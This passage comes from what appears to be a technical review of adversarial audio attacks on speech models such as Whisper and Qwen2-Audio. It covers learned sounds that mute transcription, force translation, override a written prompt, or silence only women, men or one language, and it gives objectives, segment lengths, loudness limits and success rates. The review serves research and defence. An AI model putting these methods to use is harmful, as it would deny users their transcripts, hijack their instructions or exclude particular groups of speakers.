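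Raina and colleagues tested the rival explanation and report that Whisper's speech detector did not return "no speech" for any attacked recording. This shows that the software didn't discard the text, but it may show little more. OpenAI's rule returns "no speech" only if the no-speech token is probable and the output's average log-probability is low. When a model confidently predicts the end token, that average is close to 0, its maximum, so the code would not return "no speech" however probable the no-speech token was. If Raina and colleagues used this standard rule, their result was almost guaranteed. The probability of the no-speech token would be more informative, but they don't report it.

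Work on Whisper's hallucinations gives better evidence against the rival reading, because it shows that real silence doesn't reliably mute Whisper. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds without speech to large-v2, large-v3 and large-v3-turbo (a faster version with 4 decoder layers instead of 32). All three models wrote something for every clip, even if it was only a full stop. Large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of the 42 room-tone clips.

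Other tests give a lower figure. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a test of large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech, and according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the model wrote text for 40.3% of them. The choice of sounds and the safeguards in the software could both contribute to the difference between the figures. Even at the lower figure, natural non-speech leaves the output empty only about 60% of the time, whereas the learned segments do so for at least 97.8% of recordings that contain speech. This comparison is across models, because Raina and colleagues did not attack any large version. A sound that merely resembled silence would probably stop transcription less often than the learned segments do.

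Raina and colleagues trained their segments with the no-timestamps marker supplied, so the end token had to come straight after it. They then tested the segments in Whisper's default mode, in which the end token has to follow a time token. The segments still worked, and for the multilingual models, training with the marker gave stronger segments than training without it. They take this as a further sign that they had found a genuine acoustic form of the token.

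The mismatch shows that the segment doesn't depend on one exact sequence of preceding tokens. But in both cases the end token comes just before the first word would, so the result is equally consistent with the segment making the model behave as though it had nothing left to transcribe. The authors also conclude in their appendix that the end token has no real sound, which counts against a strong version of their reading.

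A more direct test would place a segment in the middle of a recording. If the segment works like a word, the transcript should stop there, with the earlier words intact. Wong and Shen moved their segments into the recording but kept the objective of an empty transcript. With the segment half a second in, the mute rate fell to 8.2% on small.en and 0.5% on tiny.en. At 1.5 seconds, it was 4.1% on small.en but 91.2% on tiny.en. These results come from single runs and are too erratic to show which reading is right, but they confirm that the start of the recording is the best place for an attacker to put the segment.

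### Muting speech LLMs

Ma and colleagues used the same objective on Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, except that the probability also depends on the text prompt, which was "Transcribe the speech." in both training and testing. They again learned the segments on the LibriSpeech development set, but set no amplitude limit in the main experiment. The table gives mute rates on the test set.

| Segment length | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, 5 beams | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, 5 beams |
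|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

A sound of the length that suffices for Whisper medium never mutes either system, even with unlimited loudness, but it raises Qwen2-Audio's word error rate under greedy search from 6.6% to 22.1%. At 3.2 seconds, loudness hardly matters. With five beams, the mute rate on Qwen2-Audio is still 98.3% at a loudness limit of 0.02 and 97.2% at 0.005.

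For Granite-Speech, beam search cuts the mute rate at 3.2 seconds by more than half. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the default length penalty, which favours longer outputs. As a hypothetical example, suppose the correct transcript has 25 tokens. The end token and the correct first word share all the probability at the first position, and each of the other 24 tokens has a probability of 0.98. To get an empty transcript, the attacker must raise the end token's probability above 0.5 under greedy search, but above about 0.9 under a beam search that averages the log-probability over the tokens.

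The attack still disrupts Granite-Speech under beam search, however. With a 3.2-second segment, the average output is 16.2 words, and since 46% of the outputs are empty, the others must average 30 words, compared with 17.8 without an attack. Ma and colleagues observed that the model sometimes invents and repeats phrases when the segment fails to mute it. The segment mutes Qwen2-Audio just as well under beam search, presumably because it makes the end token far more probable than any word.

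Ma and colleagues attribute the two speech LLMs' need for a longer segment to their size, since they are about nine times as large as Whisper medium and success had already fallen as the Whisper models grew. That decline is small for the multilingual models, from 99.6% for tiny to 97.8% for medium, and medium.en doesn't fit the trend, at 99.5%. Size also doesn't explain the difference between the two speech LLMs. Their language models are roughly the same size, yet a 1.6-second segment mutes 95.8% of recordings on Qwen2-Audio and 17.3% on Granite-Speech with five beams.

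Several other things differ between Whisper and the speech LLMs:

- **The adapter.** In Whisper the decoder receives 32 encoder positions for a 0.64-second segment. Qwen2-Audio merges positions in pairs, so its language model receives only 16 vectors. A 1.6-second segment gives it 40, which is closer to what Whisper gets. This could account for part of the extra length.
- **The encoder.** Raina and colleagues tested no Whisper model above medium, so their results don't cover the large-v3 encoder in Qwen2-Audio, let alone the one in Granite-Speech.
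- **The language model.** Its developers trained it to answer a written request, and it often opens with a stock phrase such as "The original content of this audio is:". The end token therefore competes with the start of a reply as well as with the first spoken word.

Ma and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time. They also did not test any length between 0.64 and 1.6 seconds, so the shortest segment that works may be well below 1.6 seconds.

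### Larger and newer models

None of these three muting studies attacked Whisper large-v3 or large-v3-turbo, and Wong and Shen list turbo among the models that still need testing. This omission is important because large-v3 is widely used, with roughly 4.6 million Hugging Face downloads a month according to Zolkepli. The closest evidence is the Qwen2-Audio result, which shows that a muting sound can pass through the large-v3 encoder. That result didn't test Whisper's own decoder, which is much smaller in turbo than in large-v3.

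Newer versions of Whisper could be easier to mute. Some developers now train speech models on audio without speech to stop them from inventing text, which teaches the models to end the transcript before the first word. Zolkepli tested a version of turbo that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had trained this way. It wrote something for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, compared with 100% for the original turbo, but it also output nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. An attacker might need to do little to mute a model that already outputs nothing too often, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

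The most recent work on prepended sounds, *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), attacked 13 open speech recognition models from four families with sounds of about one second. On average, the sounds made the model put a chosen phrase before the real transcript in 97.6% of cases, and replace the whole transcript with a chosen text in 93.4%. The paper doesn't list muting among its three types of attack. It describes the earlier sounds as tied to Whisper's own tokens, although Ma and colleagues had already muted two systems that have different end tokens. Replacing a whole transcript requires making a model with a decoder stop after the chosen text, without transcribing the speech. Muting requires the same stop without any text before it, so it would probably work on those models too.

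## Can a sound also change the language, the task or whose speech is transcribed?

A learned sound can change all three, but less reliably than it can mute Whisper. It can change the language token only if the software lets Whisper choose the language. Making Whisper translate nearly every recording takes a five-second sound that may be too loud for an ordinary audio file to hold. Sounds meant to keep one group of speakers from being transcribed miss some of that group and sometimes damage everyone else's transcripts.

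### The language token

When the user sets no language, Whisper predicts one before it writes any text. This is a single classification, so it is about as simple a target as the end token. Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked it in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. For each recording, they learned a noise that, when added to the speech, shifted the prediction from the spoken language to another they had chosen. They used projected gradient descent, which Raina and colleagues later used to learn the segments that mute Whisper. The wrong choice of language then degraded transcripts in languages for which Whisper had little training data.

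Because the goal is so simple, Olivier and Raj also tried a universal version, a single 30-second noise for all recordings. They learned it on a small training set and measured the damage to transcripts on a separate test set. The objective is

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}^{(j)} + \boldsymbol{\delta}),\, y^{(j)}\big) \qquad \text{with } \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert \text{ below } \epsilon$$

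where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the noise, $\epsilon$ its size limit and $\mathcal{L}$ the error of the detector $f$ on the $j$-th training recording. If $y^{(j)}$ is the language actually spoken, the formula rewards any wrong answer, which is an easier goal than one particular wrong language. The noise fills Whisper's whole 30-second window, so an attacker would have to keep it playing while the victim speaks.

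Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, explain how one wrong token can ruin a whole transcript. They edited Whisper large-v3's internal activations and used no adversarial sound. They averaged the encoder's output for each of 16 languages and found the 15 directions along which these averages differ. Then they took a recording in one language and, in the last 11 encoder layers, replaced only the component of its representation along those directions with another language's average.

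The edit lowered the average probability of the correct language token from 96% to about 52% and raised that of the new language by 20 percentage points. Whisper predicted the new language for 28% of the recordings and produced the transcript in it. Some of these transcripts were translations, while others spelled the original sounds in the new language's script. A random edit of the same size changed almost nothing. When Yanuka and colleagues edited the encoder but supplied the correct language token, the transcript stayed in the original language and its character error rate rose by only 2 percentage points.

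An attack on the language token should therefore do little harm when the user has set the language. However, the 28% doesn't measure how often a sound would succeed, because an attacker who follows gradients can use any change in the encoder's output, not just those 15 directions.

Ordinary speech can have a similar effect without a learned attack. Yanuka and colleagues joined pairs of FLEURS clips in two different languages into recordings of about eight seconds and left the language setting to Whisper, which can assign only one language per window. The half in the assigned language was transcribed almost as accurately as usual, but the word error rate of the other half rose by 74 points, and Whisper produced no text for it in 218 of 286 recordings. A foreign sentence played before someone speaks could therefore remove that person's words from the transcript. It would be a poor attack, because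 the sentence in these tests was about as long as the speech, and Whisper might just as easily assign the speaker's language and drop the foreign sentence.

### Making Whisper translate

The software normally supplies the task tag, unlike the language token, so a sound cannot replace it. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, looked for an audio segment that would make Whisper medium translate French speech into English while the tag was still set to "transcribe". They left out the smaller models because those translate poorly even when the tag is set to "translate".

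To get the training targets, they ran Whisper on each French recording with the "translate" tag and kept its English output. The attacker therefore needs no human translations. The segment then has to make that same output probable under the wrong tag. Written as a sum of logarithms, the objective is

$$\hat{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} \sum_{j} \sum_{m} \log P\big(y^{(j)}_m \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x}^{(j)},\, \text{transcribe},\, y^{(j)}_{<m}\big)$$

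where $y^{(j)}_m$ is the $m$-th token of the English output for recording $j$. The muting objective has one term per recording, and this one has a term for every token of the translation.

Raina and Gales learned segments of three strengths on the FLEURS training set and tested them on its test set. They used an automatic language detector to estimate the probability that each output was in English. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, and COMET, in which a neural network rates the translation. Higher scores are better on both.

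| Whisper's setting | Loudness limit | Length | English | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transcribe, no segment | – | – | 0.0% | 0.42 | 14.9 |
| transcribe, weak | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 8.63 | 16.5 |
| transcribe, medium | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 11.0 | 32.9 |
| transcribe, strong | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 17.5 | 47.4 |
| translate, no segment | – | – | 100% | 17.4 | 51.0 |

With the strong segment, Whisper's translations score as well on BLEU as those it makes when a user asks for them, and slightly lower on COMET. The wording differs, and the attacked output has a word error rate of 21.3% against the output of Whisper's real translation mode.

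The weak segment has the same length and loudness limit as the sounds that mute Whisper. On the same model, one of those sounds muted 97.8% of audiobook recordings, while the weak segment produced English output for only about 43% of the French recordings. The comparison is rough because both the speech and the objective differ, but it supports the expectation that changing the task is harder than causing an empty transcript.

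### All or nothing

Raina and Gales found that almost every output was either English or not, so the average of 42.9% English reflects how many recordings switched language rather than a mixture of French and English in every output. They ranked the recordings by how English the output was and computed BLEU over a growing share of them, starting with the most English. The score changed abruptly at 43% of the recordings for the weak segment, 62% for the medium one and 98% for the strong one, almost exactly the averages in the table. A stronger segment therefore raises the average by switching more recordings to English.

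This is probably because the decoder chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, so a small difference at the start can change the whole text. Suppose that, with the segment in front, Whisper gives "Le" a probability of 0.5 at the first position and "The" 0.4. Greedy search writes "Le", and then the text so far, the language token and the task tag all make French more likely. A slightly stronger segment would change the first word to "The", and the English already written would then make more English likely, as the attacker wants.

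The language detector may exaggerate the split, because such programs tend to assign a very high probability to one language for any full sentence, even one with a few foreign words. The jump in BLEU is better evidence, since mixed outputs would have received intermediate scores and made the change more gradual.

A user therefore cannot tell from the text that an attack was tried and failed. With the weak segment, more than half of the French recordings would still produce French transcripts, so someone who checked a few of them might notice nothing wrong.

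### A limit beyond full scale

The strong segment's loudness limit of 2.0 is odd, because audio samples normally range from −1 to 1 and an ordinary 16-bit audio file cannot store values outside that range. Saving the segment to such a file cuts any sample beyond ±1 back to ±1, which distorts the sound. A microphone recording the segment from a loudspeaker has a similar ceiling. Only someone who can pass floating-point numbers straight to the model, such as a researcher, can be sure of delivering the segment as learned.

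Raina and Gales don't report how many samples of the finished segment exceed 1. If few do, clipping would change little. An attacker could also halve the volume of the whole file, which would make the speech quieter too, or repeat the training with a limit of 1. Raina and Gales tested none of these options. Until someone does, the best result for a segment that certainly fits into an ordinary file is the medium segment's 62.4%.

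Even that segment may peak at a fifth of full scale, ten times the limit for the muting sounds, so it would be much harder to mistake for faint static. The length grows eightfold and the loudness limit tenfold from medium to strong, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A five-second segment with a loudness limit of 0.2 might work nearly as well as the strong one.

### German, Russian and Korean

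Raina and Gales repeated the strong attack on three other languages, training a new segment for each on recordings in that language. Each segment was tested only on the language it was trained on, so the results show that the method also works for languages other than French, but not that a segment transfers between languages.

| Speech | English | BLEU, attack / real translation mode | COMET, attack / real translation mode | Word error rate between the two outputs | of which insertions |
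|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2% | 17.5 / 17.4 | 47.4 / 51.0 | 21.3% | 6.7 |
| German | 95.5% | 13.0 / 18.9 | 23.8 / 45.0 | 51.3% | 18.9 |
| Russian | 95.4% | 10.4 / 14.6 | 16.8 / 40.6 | 55.9% | 32.7 |
| Korean | 98.1% | 8.46 / 9.68 | 18.4 / 34.9 | 64.1% | 31.7 |

Under the attack, Whisper nearly always outputs English, but its translations are clearly worse than normal for every language except French. Raina and Gales developed the attack on French, so their settings may suit that language best.

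Much of the loss comes from words that Whisper adds. In 167 of the Russian recordings, the translation begins with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appears in only one translation without the attack. Raina and Gales suggest that the segment sounds like these words to Whisper, which transcribes the segment and then translates the speech. The phrase can't account for all the added words. English transcripts of FLEURS recordings average about 22 words, so even if the five-word phrase appeared in every translation, it would add only about 22 points of insertions, and the Russian figure is 32.7.

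The training objective may encourage such openings. During training, each token's probability is computed from the correct earlier words, so a segment that favours "however" is penalised slightly at the first position and not at all afterwards. In real use, Whisper continues from the words it has already written. An English opening also helps the attack, because the decoder then continues in English. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced such openings with their *GhostPrefix* sounds.

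For all four languages, the segment could be overriding the task tag, or it could be causing Whisper to output English despite the language token. These are hard to tell apart because Whisper's two tasks differ mainly in output language when the speech isn't English, and there is no third task to test. Yanuka and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against the second explanation, since shifting the encoder's language estimate had little effect once the correct language token was in place. But they edited large-v3 rather than medium, and a learned sound can alter more than the language estimate.

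### Overriding a written prompt

Speech LLMs do have other tasks, and *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that audio can act as both data and instruction in these models. Ma and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio in the opposite direction from the Whisper experiment. They prompted the model to translate English speech into French, and the learned sound was meant to make it transcribe the speech in English instead.

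They trained two versions of the sound. The target for one was the transcript that Qwen2-Audio produces when asked for one, and the target for the other was the human transcript from LibriSpeech. They then tested both with the French prompt and with a Chinese translation prompt that they had not used in training.

| Prompt | Training target | Word error rate against the English transcript | Output in English | Output in the requested language |
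|---|---|---|---|---|
| transcribe | no sound | 5.2% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| translate into French | no sound | 89.2% | 17.5% | 80.8% |
| translate into French | model's own transcripts | 6.3% | 96.0% | 0.2% |
| translate into French | human transcripts | 7.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% |
| translate into Chinese | no sound | 66.4% | 32.0% | 63.0% |
| translate into Chinese | model's own transcripts | 6.4% | 96.0% | 0.0% |
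| translate into Chinese | human transcripts | 7.1% | 96.2% | 0.6% |

Both sounds stop nearly all translation, and the transcripts are almost as good as those the model writes when asked to transcribe. The Chinese result shows transfer across tasks, though the tasks are closely related. The sounds strengthen a tendency Qwen2-Audio already has, which helps the attacker. Without any attack, about a sixth of its answers to the French prompt and a third of those to the Chinese prompt are in English.

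These figures are ambiguous in the same way as those for Whisper. A model that should translate English speech into French but writes English instead will naturally produce a transcript. A sound that only made Qwen2-Audio answer in English would therefore produce the same table as one that made it transcribe. Ma and colleagues' next test separates the two effects. They kept the sounds but asked the model for the speaker's gender, with the answer in English, French or Chinese. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of output in English.

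| Language requested for the answer | No sound | Trained on the model's own transcripts | Trained on human transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7 / 100 | 90.7 / 100 | 60.8 / 99.4 |
| French | 91.7 / 17.8 | 91.5 / 95.3 | 55.6 / 95.9 |
| Chinese | 92.7 / 12.9 | 89.7 / 57.6 | 66.6 / 62.0 |

The sound trained on the model's own transcripts mostly changes the language, not the task. Qwen2-Audio still identifies the speaker's gender almost as well as before, but answers in English when the prompt asks for French. With the other sound, the model often transcribes the speech instead of answering. If transcripts replaced all the lost correct answers, this sound changed the task in about a third of the cases where the prompt asked for an answer in English. Neither sound works fully on the Chinese version of the question, where roughly 40% of the output is still not English.

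Ma and colleagues think that the human transcripts, being cleaner targets, made the sound fit the transcription task too closely. Another possible explanation is that human transcripts require the sound to change more than the language. The model's own transcript is the text it would write anyway once it has settled on English, so a sound trained on it has little else to change. A human transcript differs from the model's in about one word in twenty, and the sound has to push the model further from its usual behaviour to produce those words. Training on human transcripts rewritten in the model's own style could help distinguish between the two explanations.

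The Whisper segments also had the model's own output as their target. By analogy, they too may control the language more than the task.

### Silencing only some speakers

Ma and colleagues also trained sounds that mute Qwen2-Audio for one group of speakers but leave it working for everyone else. The training rewards an end token as the first output for recordings from the chosen group, as in ordinary muting, and the normal transcript for all other recordings. The same sound precedes every recording, so the model's response has to depend on the voice that follows.

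They tried this first with gender, on the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets and with a prompt that asked for transcription.

| Aim of the sound | Speakers | Mute rate | Average output length | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no sound | men | 0.0% | 16.5 words | 5.9% |
| no sound | women | 0.0% | 19.1 words | 4.5% |
| mute women | men | 14.7% | 14.4 words | 19.4% |
| mute women | women | 92.2% | 2.2 words | 89.2% |
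| mute men | men | 71.2% | 4.8 words | 73.2% |
| mute men | women | 0.3% | 18.9 words | 6.6% |

The sound aimed at women mutes nearly all of the women's recordings and one in seven of the men's. The sound aimed at men has little effect on the women's recordings but fails to mute more than a quarter of the men's. Here too, the effect on a recording seems to be nearly all or nothing, since the men's recordings that aren't muted produce transcripts of normal length, about 17 words on average, under either sound.

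A sound that mutes only some speakers is harder to notice than one that mutes everyone, because a test with an unaffected voice would find nothing wrong. Ma and colleagues warn that such a sound could also deny a service to one demographic group while others use the service normally.

They then tested selection by language on FLEURS, with a separate sound for each aim. For Chinese, the error rate counts characters instead of words.

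| Aim of the sound | Mute rate, targeted language | Mute rate, other language | Error rate, other language: without sound → with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| mute English, keep French | 85.4% | 0.0% | 10.3% → 12.6% |
| mute French, keep English | 62.1% | 2.6% | 5.6% → 19.0% |
| mute English, keep Chinese | 85.4% | 0.0% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| mute Chinese, keep English | 92.6% | 0.0% | 5.6% → 14.9% |

The error rate for English more than triples when French is the target and rises more than two and a half times when Chinese is. Ma and colleagues say that the model's performance on the other language does not suffer significantly, which is fair for French and Chinese but not for English. When Chinese is the target, none of the English transcripts are empty and most of the errors are wrong words, so an English speaker would still get a transcript, though a noticeably worse one.

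They also suggest that the attack works better between English and Chinese because those languages are easier to tell apart than English and French. The figures support this in only one direction. Chinese is easier to mute than French, but the mute rate for English is 85.4% whether the sound is meant to leave Chinese or French unmuted.

To find out how the sounds select by gender, Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for each speaker's gender and recorded the probability it gave to "male". Under the sound aimed at women, the average output became longer as that probability rose, and the sound aimed at men showed a similar link. The attack thus seems to rely on a distinction the model already makes, and a man whose voice the model classifies as a woman's is more likely to go untranscribed when the sound targets women.

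The model's gender estimate may also explain why most of the mistakes involve men. The sound aimed at women wrongly mutes 14.7% of men and fails to mute 7.8% of women, while the sound aimed at men fails to mute 28.8% of men and wrongly mutes 0.3% of women. In both settings, the model treats men as women more often than the reverse. This would happen if Qwen2-Audio generally tends to mistake men for women, which could be tested by measuring its gender accuracy separately for each group.

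## Does the sound still work on recordings from other datasets?

The sound mostly still works on other English transcription datasets. Raina and colleagues learned their segments on audiobooks, and on every Whisper model they tried, the same sound muted more than 92% of TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. Ma and colleagues found similar rates on Qwen2-Audio. It is less clear why the sounds transfer so well, or how much noise and distance would stop them from working.

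### Whisper on talks, television and volunteers' recordings

This test changes only the recordings. Each of the eight models keeps the 0.64-second segment learned on LibriSpeech, and the task is still to transcribe English. The table gives mute rates.

| Model | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | TED-LIUM 3 (talks) | MGB (BBC television) | Artie Bias (volunteers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
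| tiny | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| base.en | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| base | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| small.en | 98.6% | 93.1% | 98.3% | 92.4% |
| small | 98.7% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| medium.en | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| medium | 97.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

Averaged over the models, the attack succeeds on 99.1% of audiobook recordings and about 98% of recordings in each of the other datasets, so it fails about twice as often on the new datasets. Of the 24 results on new datasets, 20 are above 96%, and the lowest is 92.4%, for small.en on Artie Bias.

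In nine of the 24 cases, the segment does better on the new dataset than on audiobooks, including on all three new datasets for tiny.en and medium.en. These gains are at most 0.8 points, since there is little room above 99%. Whisper's 30-second window may explain some of them, because LibriSpeech, the audiobook dataset, probably contains a few recordings longer than that, while Artie Bias recordings average five seconds. On tiny.en, the segment fails on about nine audiobook recordings and on no Artie Bias recordings.

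Only three results are more than three points below the audiobook rate: small.en on TED talks and on Artie Bias, and small on television. No dataset is hard for every model. The segment for small works better on TED talks than on audiobooks and worst on television, whereas the segment for small.en works almost as well on television as on audiobooks. Transcript length doesn't explain the pattern, because small.en's two weak datasets have the longest and the shortest transcripts of the four. The difficulty of the speech doesn't explain it either, because television is where small.en makes the most errors without an attack (a word error rate of 14.1%).

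Where the sound works less well therefore seems to depend on the individual segment or model rather than on the dataset. Raina and colleagues report only one segment per model, so their results can't show whether the segment or the model is responsible. Learning a second segment for small.en from a different random start would show whether the attack is weaker on the same datasets again.

Small.en's shortfall on TED talks may come from only a few speakers. Ma and colleagues count 15 speakers in the 1,155 test recordings, or about 77 recordings each. The audiobook segment fails on about 80 recordings, so one or two speakers, or one badly recorded hall, could account for most of the failures. Artie Bias has 969 speakers, so the roughly 130 failures there probably come from many people.

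When the segment fails to mute a recording from the new datasets, it also seems to remove less of the transcript than it did on audiobooks. Dividing the average output length by the share of recordings that aren't muted gives the average number of words in the transcripts of unmuted recordings. For small.en on TED talks, that is 1.71 / 0.069, or about 25 words, and an ordinary TED transcript has 24.4. On audiobooks, the transcripts of unmuted recordings had lost about two-thirds of their words. Unless the unmuted TED recordings were unusually long, the segment hardly affected them.

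For someone who wants to hide speech from Whisper, the share of all words that Whisper still transcribes may matter more than the mute rate. With small.en, that share rises from 0.8% on audiobooks to 7.0% on TED talks. With medium, it is 3.1% on audiobooks and 2.8% on Artie Bias, even though the mute rate is slightly lower on Artie Bias.

The transfer shows that the segment doesn't depend on some peculiarity of audiobooks. Raina and colleagues also take it as a sign that the segment is an acoustic form of the end token. But a sound that merely made Whisper behave as if nothing were left to transcribe should work on television and TED talks too, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

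### Qwen2-Audio

Ma and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Qwen2-Audio, prompting it to transcribe the audio. Their segment, also learned on LibriSpeech, muted 99.9% of recordings from audiobooks, 96.7% from TED talks, 98.0% from the BBC and 99.2% from Artie Bias. It also muted all 645 English recordings in the FLEURS test set.

The attack is least effective on TED talks for this model, but its failures are milder than on small.en. It fails on 3.3% of the TED recordings, and the average output across all of them is 0.1 words, so each failure produces only a few words on average.

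This segment had an advantage over those for Whisper because it lasts 3.2 seconds, five times as long, and had no loudness limit. Ma and colleagues also learned quieter segments, which worked almost as well on audiobooks, but they report no results for these on other English datasets. A quiet segment might transfer as well as the loud one, but this needs testing because a loudness limit can matter a lot in other settings. With a limit of 0.02, the sound that mutes English while leaving French alone muted 21.6% of English recordings, down from 85.4% without a limit.

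### Why the sound might carry over

One possible reason is the small number of learned values, which Raina and colleagues credit for the lack of overfitting in training. But they checked for overfitting only on audiobooks, so they could have detected overfitting to particular recordings but not to the way people read books aloud. Neither Cambridge study reports whether segments with fewer values transfer better.

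The target may also help muting sounds transfer, because the end token is the same whatever the speaker says, whereas a translation depends on the subject and style of the speech. If so, task-control sounds should lose more of their effect than muting sounds on a new dataset. The Cambridge researchers learned and tested each task-control sound on the same dataset, so they can't confirm this yet.

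Another possible reason is that the segment influences the first prediction much more than the speech does. The saliency measurements for successful attacks are consistent with this, but they cover only LibriSpeech. They also don't predict which segments transfer well. For medium.en, the segment's saliency is about 26 times that of the speech, one of the lowest ratios of the eight models, yet this segment works on at least 99.7% of recordings in every new dataset. For small.en, the ratio is 163, but the segment transfers worst.

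A better predictor might be the margin by which the end token wins. Where the first word belongs, greedy search returns nothing if

$$m(\mathbf{x}) = \ell_{\text{eot}} - \max_{j \neq \text{eot}} \ell_j > 0$$

where $\ell_{\text{eot}}$ is the end token's score and the second term is the best score of any other token. The mute rate counts how often $m$ is positive but ignores its size. Suppose, for illustration, that the margins on audiobooks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, and that a new dataset lowers every margin by 2:

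| Average margin on audiobooks | Mute rate on audiobooks | Mute rate on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.2% | 94.5% |
| 9 | 99.98% | 99.7% |

Both segments look nearly perfect on audiobooks, but one loses almost five points and the other almost nothing. Differences like this could explain why the small.en and medium.en segments start less than a point apart and end up more than seven points apart on Artie Bias. Raina and colleagues don't report the margins, but anyone with the segments could measure them on all four datasets. This would also show whether each dataset shifts every model's margins in the same way.

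### Sounds that don't aim at the end token

Attacks that don't target a special token, such as the end token, also transfer across datasets. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) made Qwen2-Audio interpret speech as a chosen phrase, whatever the speaker said. They used gradients from the speech encoder alone, because many companies combine a public encoder with a private language model.

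They first had a speech synthesiser say the phrase and recorded the encoder's output. Then they learned one fixed sound $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that, when added to any recording, makes the encoder's output resemble that of the phrase:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(\mathbf{h}_t(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, \mathbf{h}_t^{\text{target}}\big)\Big)\right] \qquad \text{with } |\delta_n| \le 0.02 \text{ for every sample } n$$

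Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the encoder's vector at position $t$ and $L$ is the number of positions. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the sum is zero when the encoder's output matches the phrase at every position. The attack doesn't have to target the language model separately, because the model receives roughly what it would if someone had spoken the phrase.

Skipping the language model halved the memory needed and made training 3.7 times as fast. Ziv and colleagues don't report how often an attack through the whole model would have succeeded, so we don't know how much, if at all, using only the encoder lowered the success rate.

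They learned the sounds on LibriSpeech and tested each on three datasets, using 1,000 recordings from every one. MInDS-14 contains telephone-style speech with American, British and Australian accents, and Speech Commands consists of single words in one-second clips. The output had to match the target phrase exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. (For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted common misspellings of the name.)

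| Target phrase | LibriSpeech test part | MInDS-14 | Speech Commands | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 79.4% | 78.1% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| "Unlock the door" | 94.5% | 97.7% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| "I will delete your data" | 89.0% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages include the LibriSpeech test set, so they aren't only results on other datasets. Excluding it changes them little, to 69.6%, 91.6% and 92.8%. Two of the phrases do better on telephone-style speech than on audiobooks. Ziv and colleagues suggest that "Hey Qwen" does worse on Speech Commands because the clips are so short. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longest phrase does best on those clips.

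*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer for Semantic Gambit, a non-universal attack that makes a new sound for each recording while the person is still speaking. The attack transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and a language model predicts the next words. A generator network turns the audio, transcript and predicted words into a three-second disturbance, which the attacker adds to the speech that follows. The attack aims to cause errors of any kind in wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model without an end token.

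They trained one generator on LibriSpeech and another on Common Voice, the source of Artie Bias, and tested each on both datasets. The table gives the percentage of recordings whose word error rate rose by at least 10 points.

| Speech heard first | Test on LibriSpeech: trained on LibriSpeech / Common Voice | Test on Common Voice: trained on LibriSpeech / Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 76.5% / 61.2% | 98.3% / 98.0% |
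| 2 s | 77.0% / 66.5% | 97.8% / 98.1% |
| 3 s | 64.3% / 63.2% | 96.2% / 97.4% |
| 4 s | 60.6% / 52.3% | 94.0% / 95.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the generator doesn't overfit to its training dataset. The two generators are almost equal by this measure on Common Voice, but the test is easy there because the model's word error rate is already about 26% without an attack, and nearly any disturbance adds 10 points. On LibriSpeech, where the error rate without an attack is 2%, the generator trained on Common Voice does worse at every length, by 1 to 15 points.

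When the generators hear two seconds of speech first, most of the gap comes from long recordings. They succeed on 91.2% and 89.7% of LibriSpeech recordings with 6 to 15 words, but on 74.9% and 63.1% of longer ones. All these tests assume that the disturbance starts as soon as the listening ends, although the software needs 0.56 to 0.73 seconds to produce it.

Having few learned values may help muting transfer across datasets, but Semantic Gambit shows that transfer doesn't require it. Its generator has about 7.3 million learned values, over 700 times as many as a Whisper segment, and it still works on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

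It would be a mistake to rank these attacks by their success rates, because each study counts something different as success.

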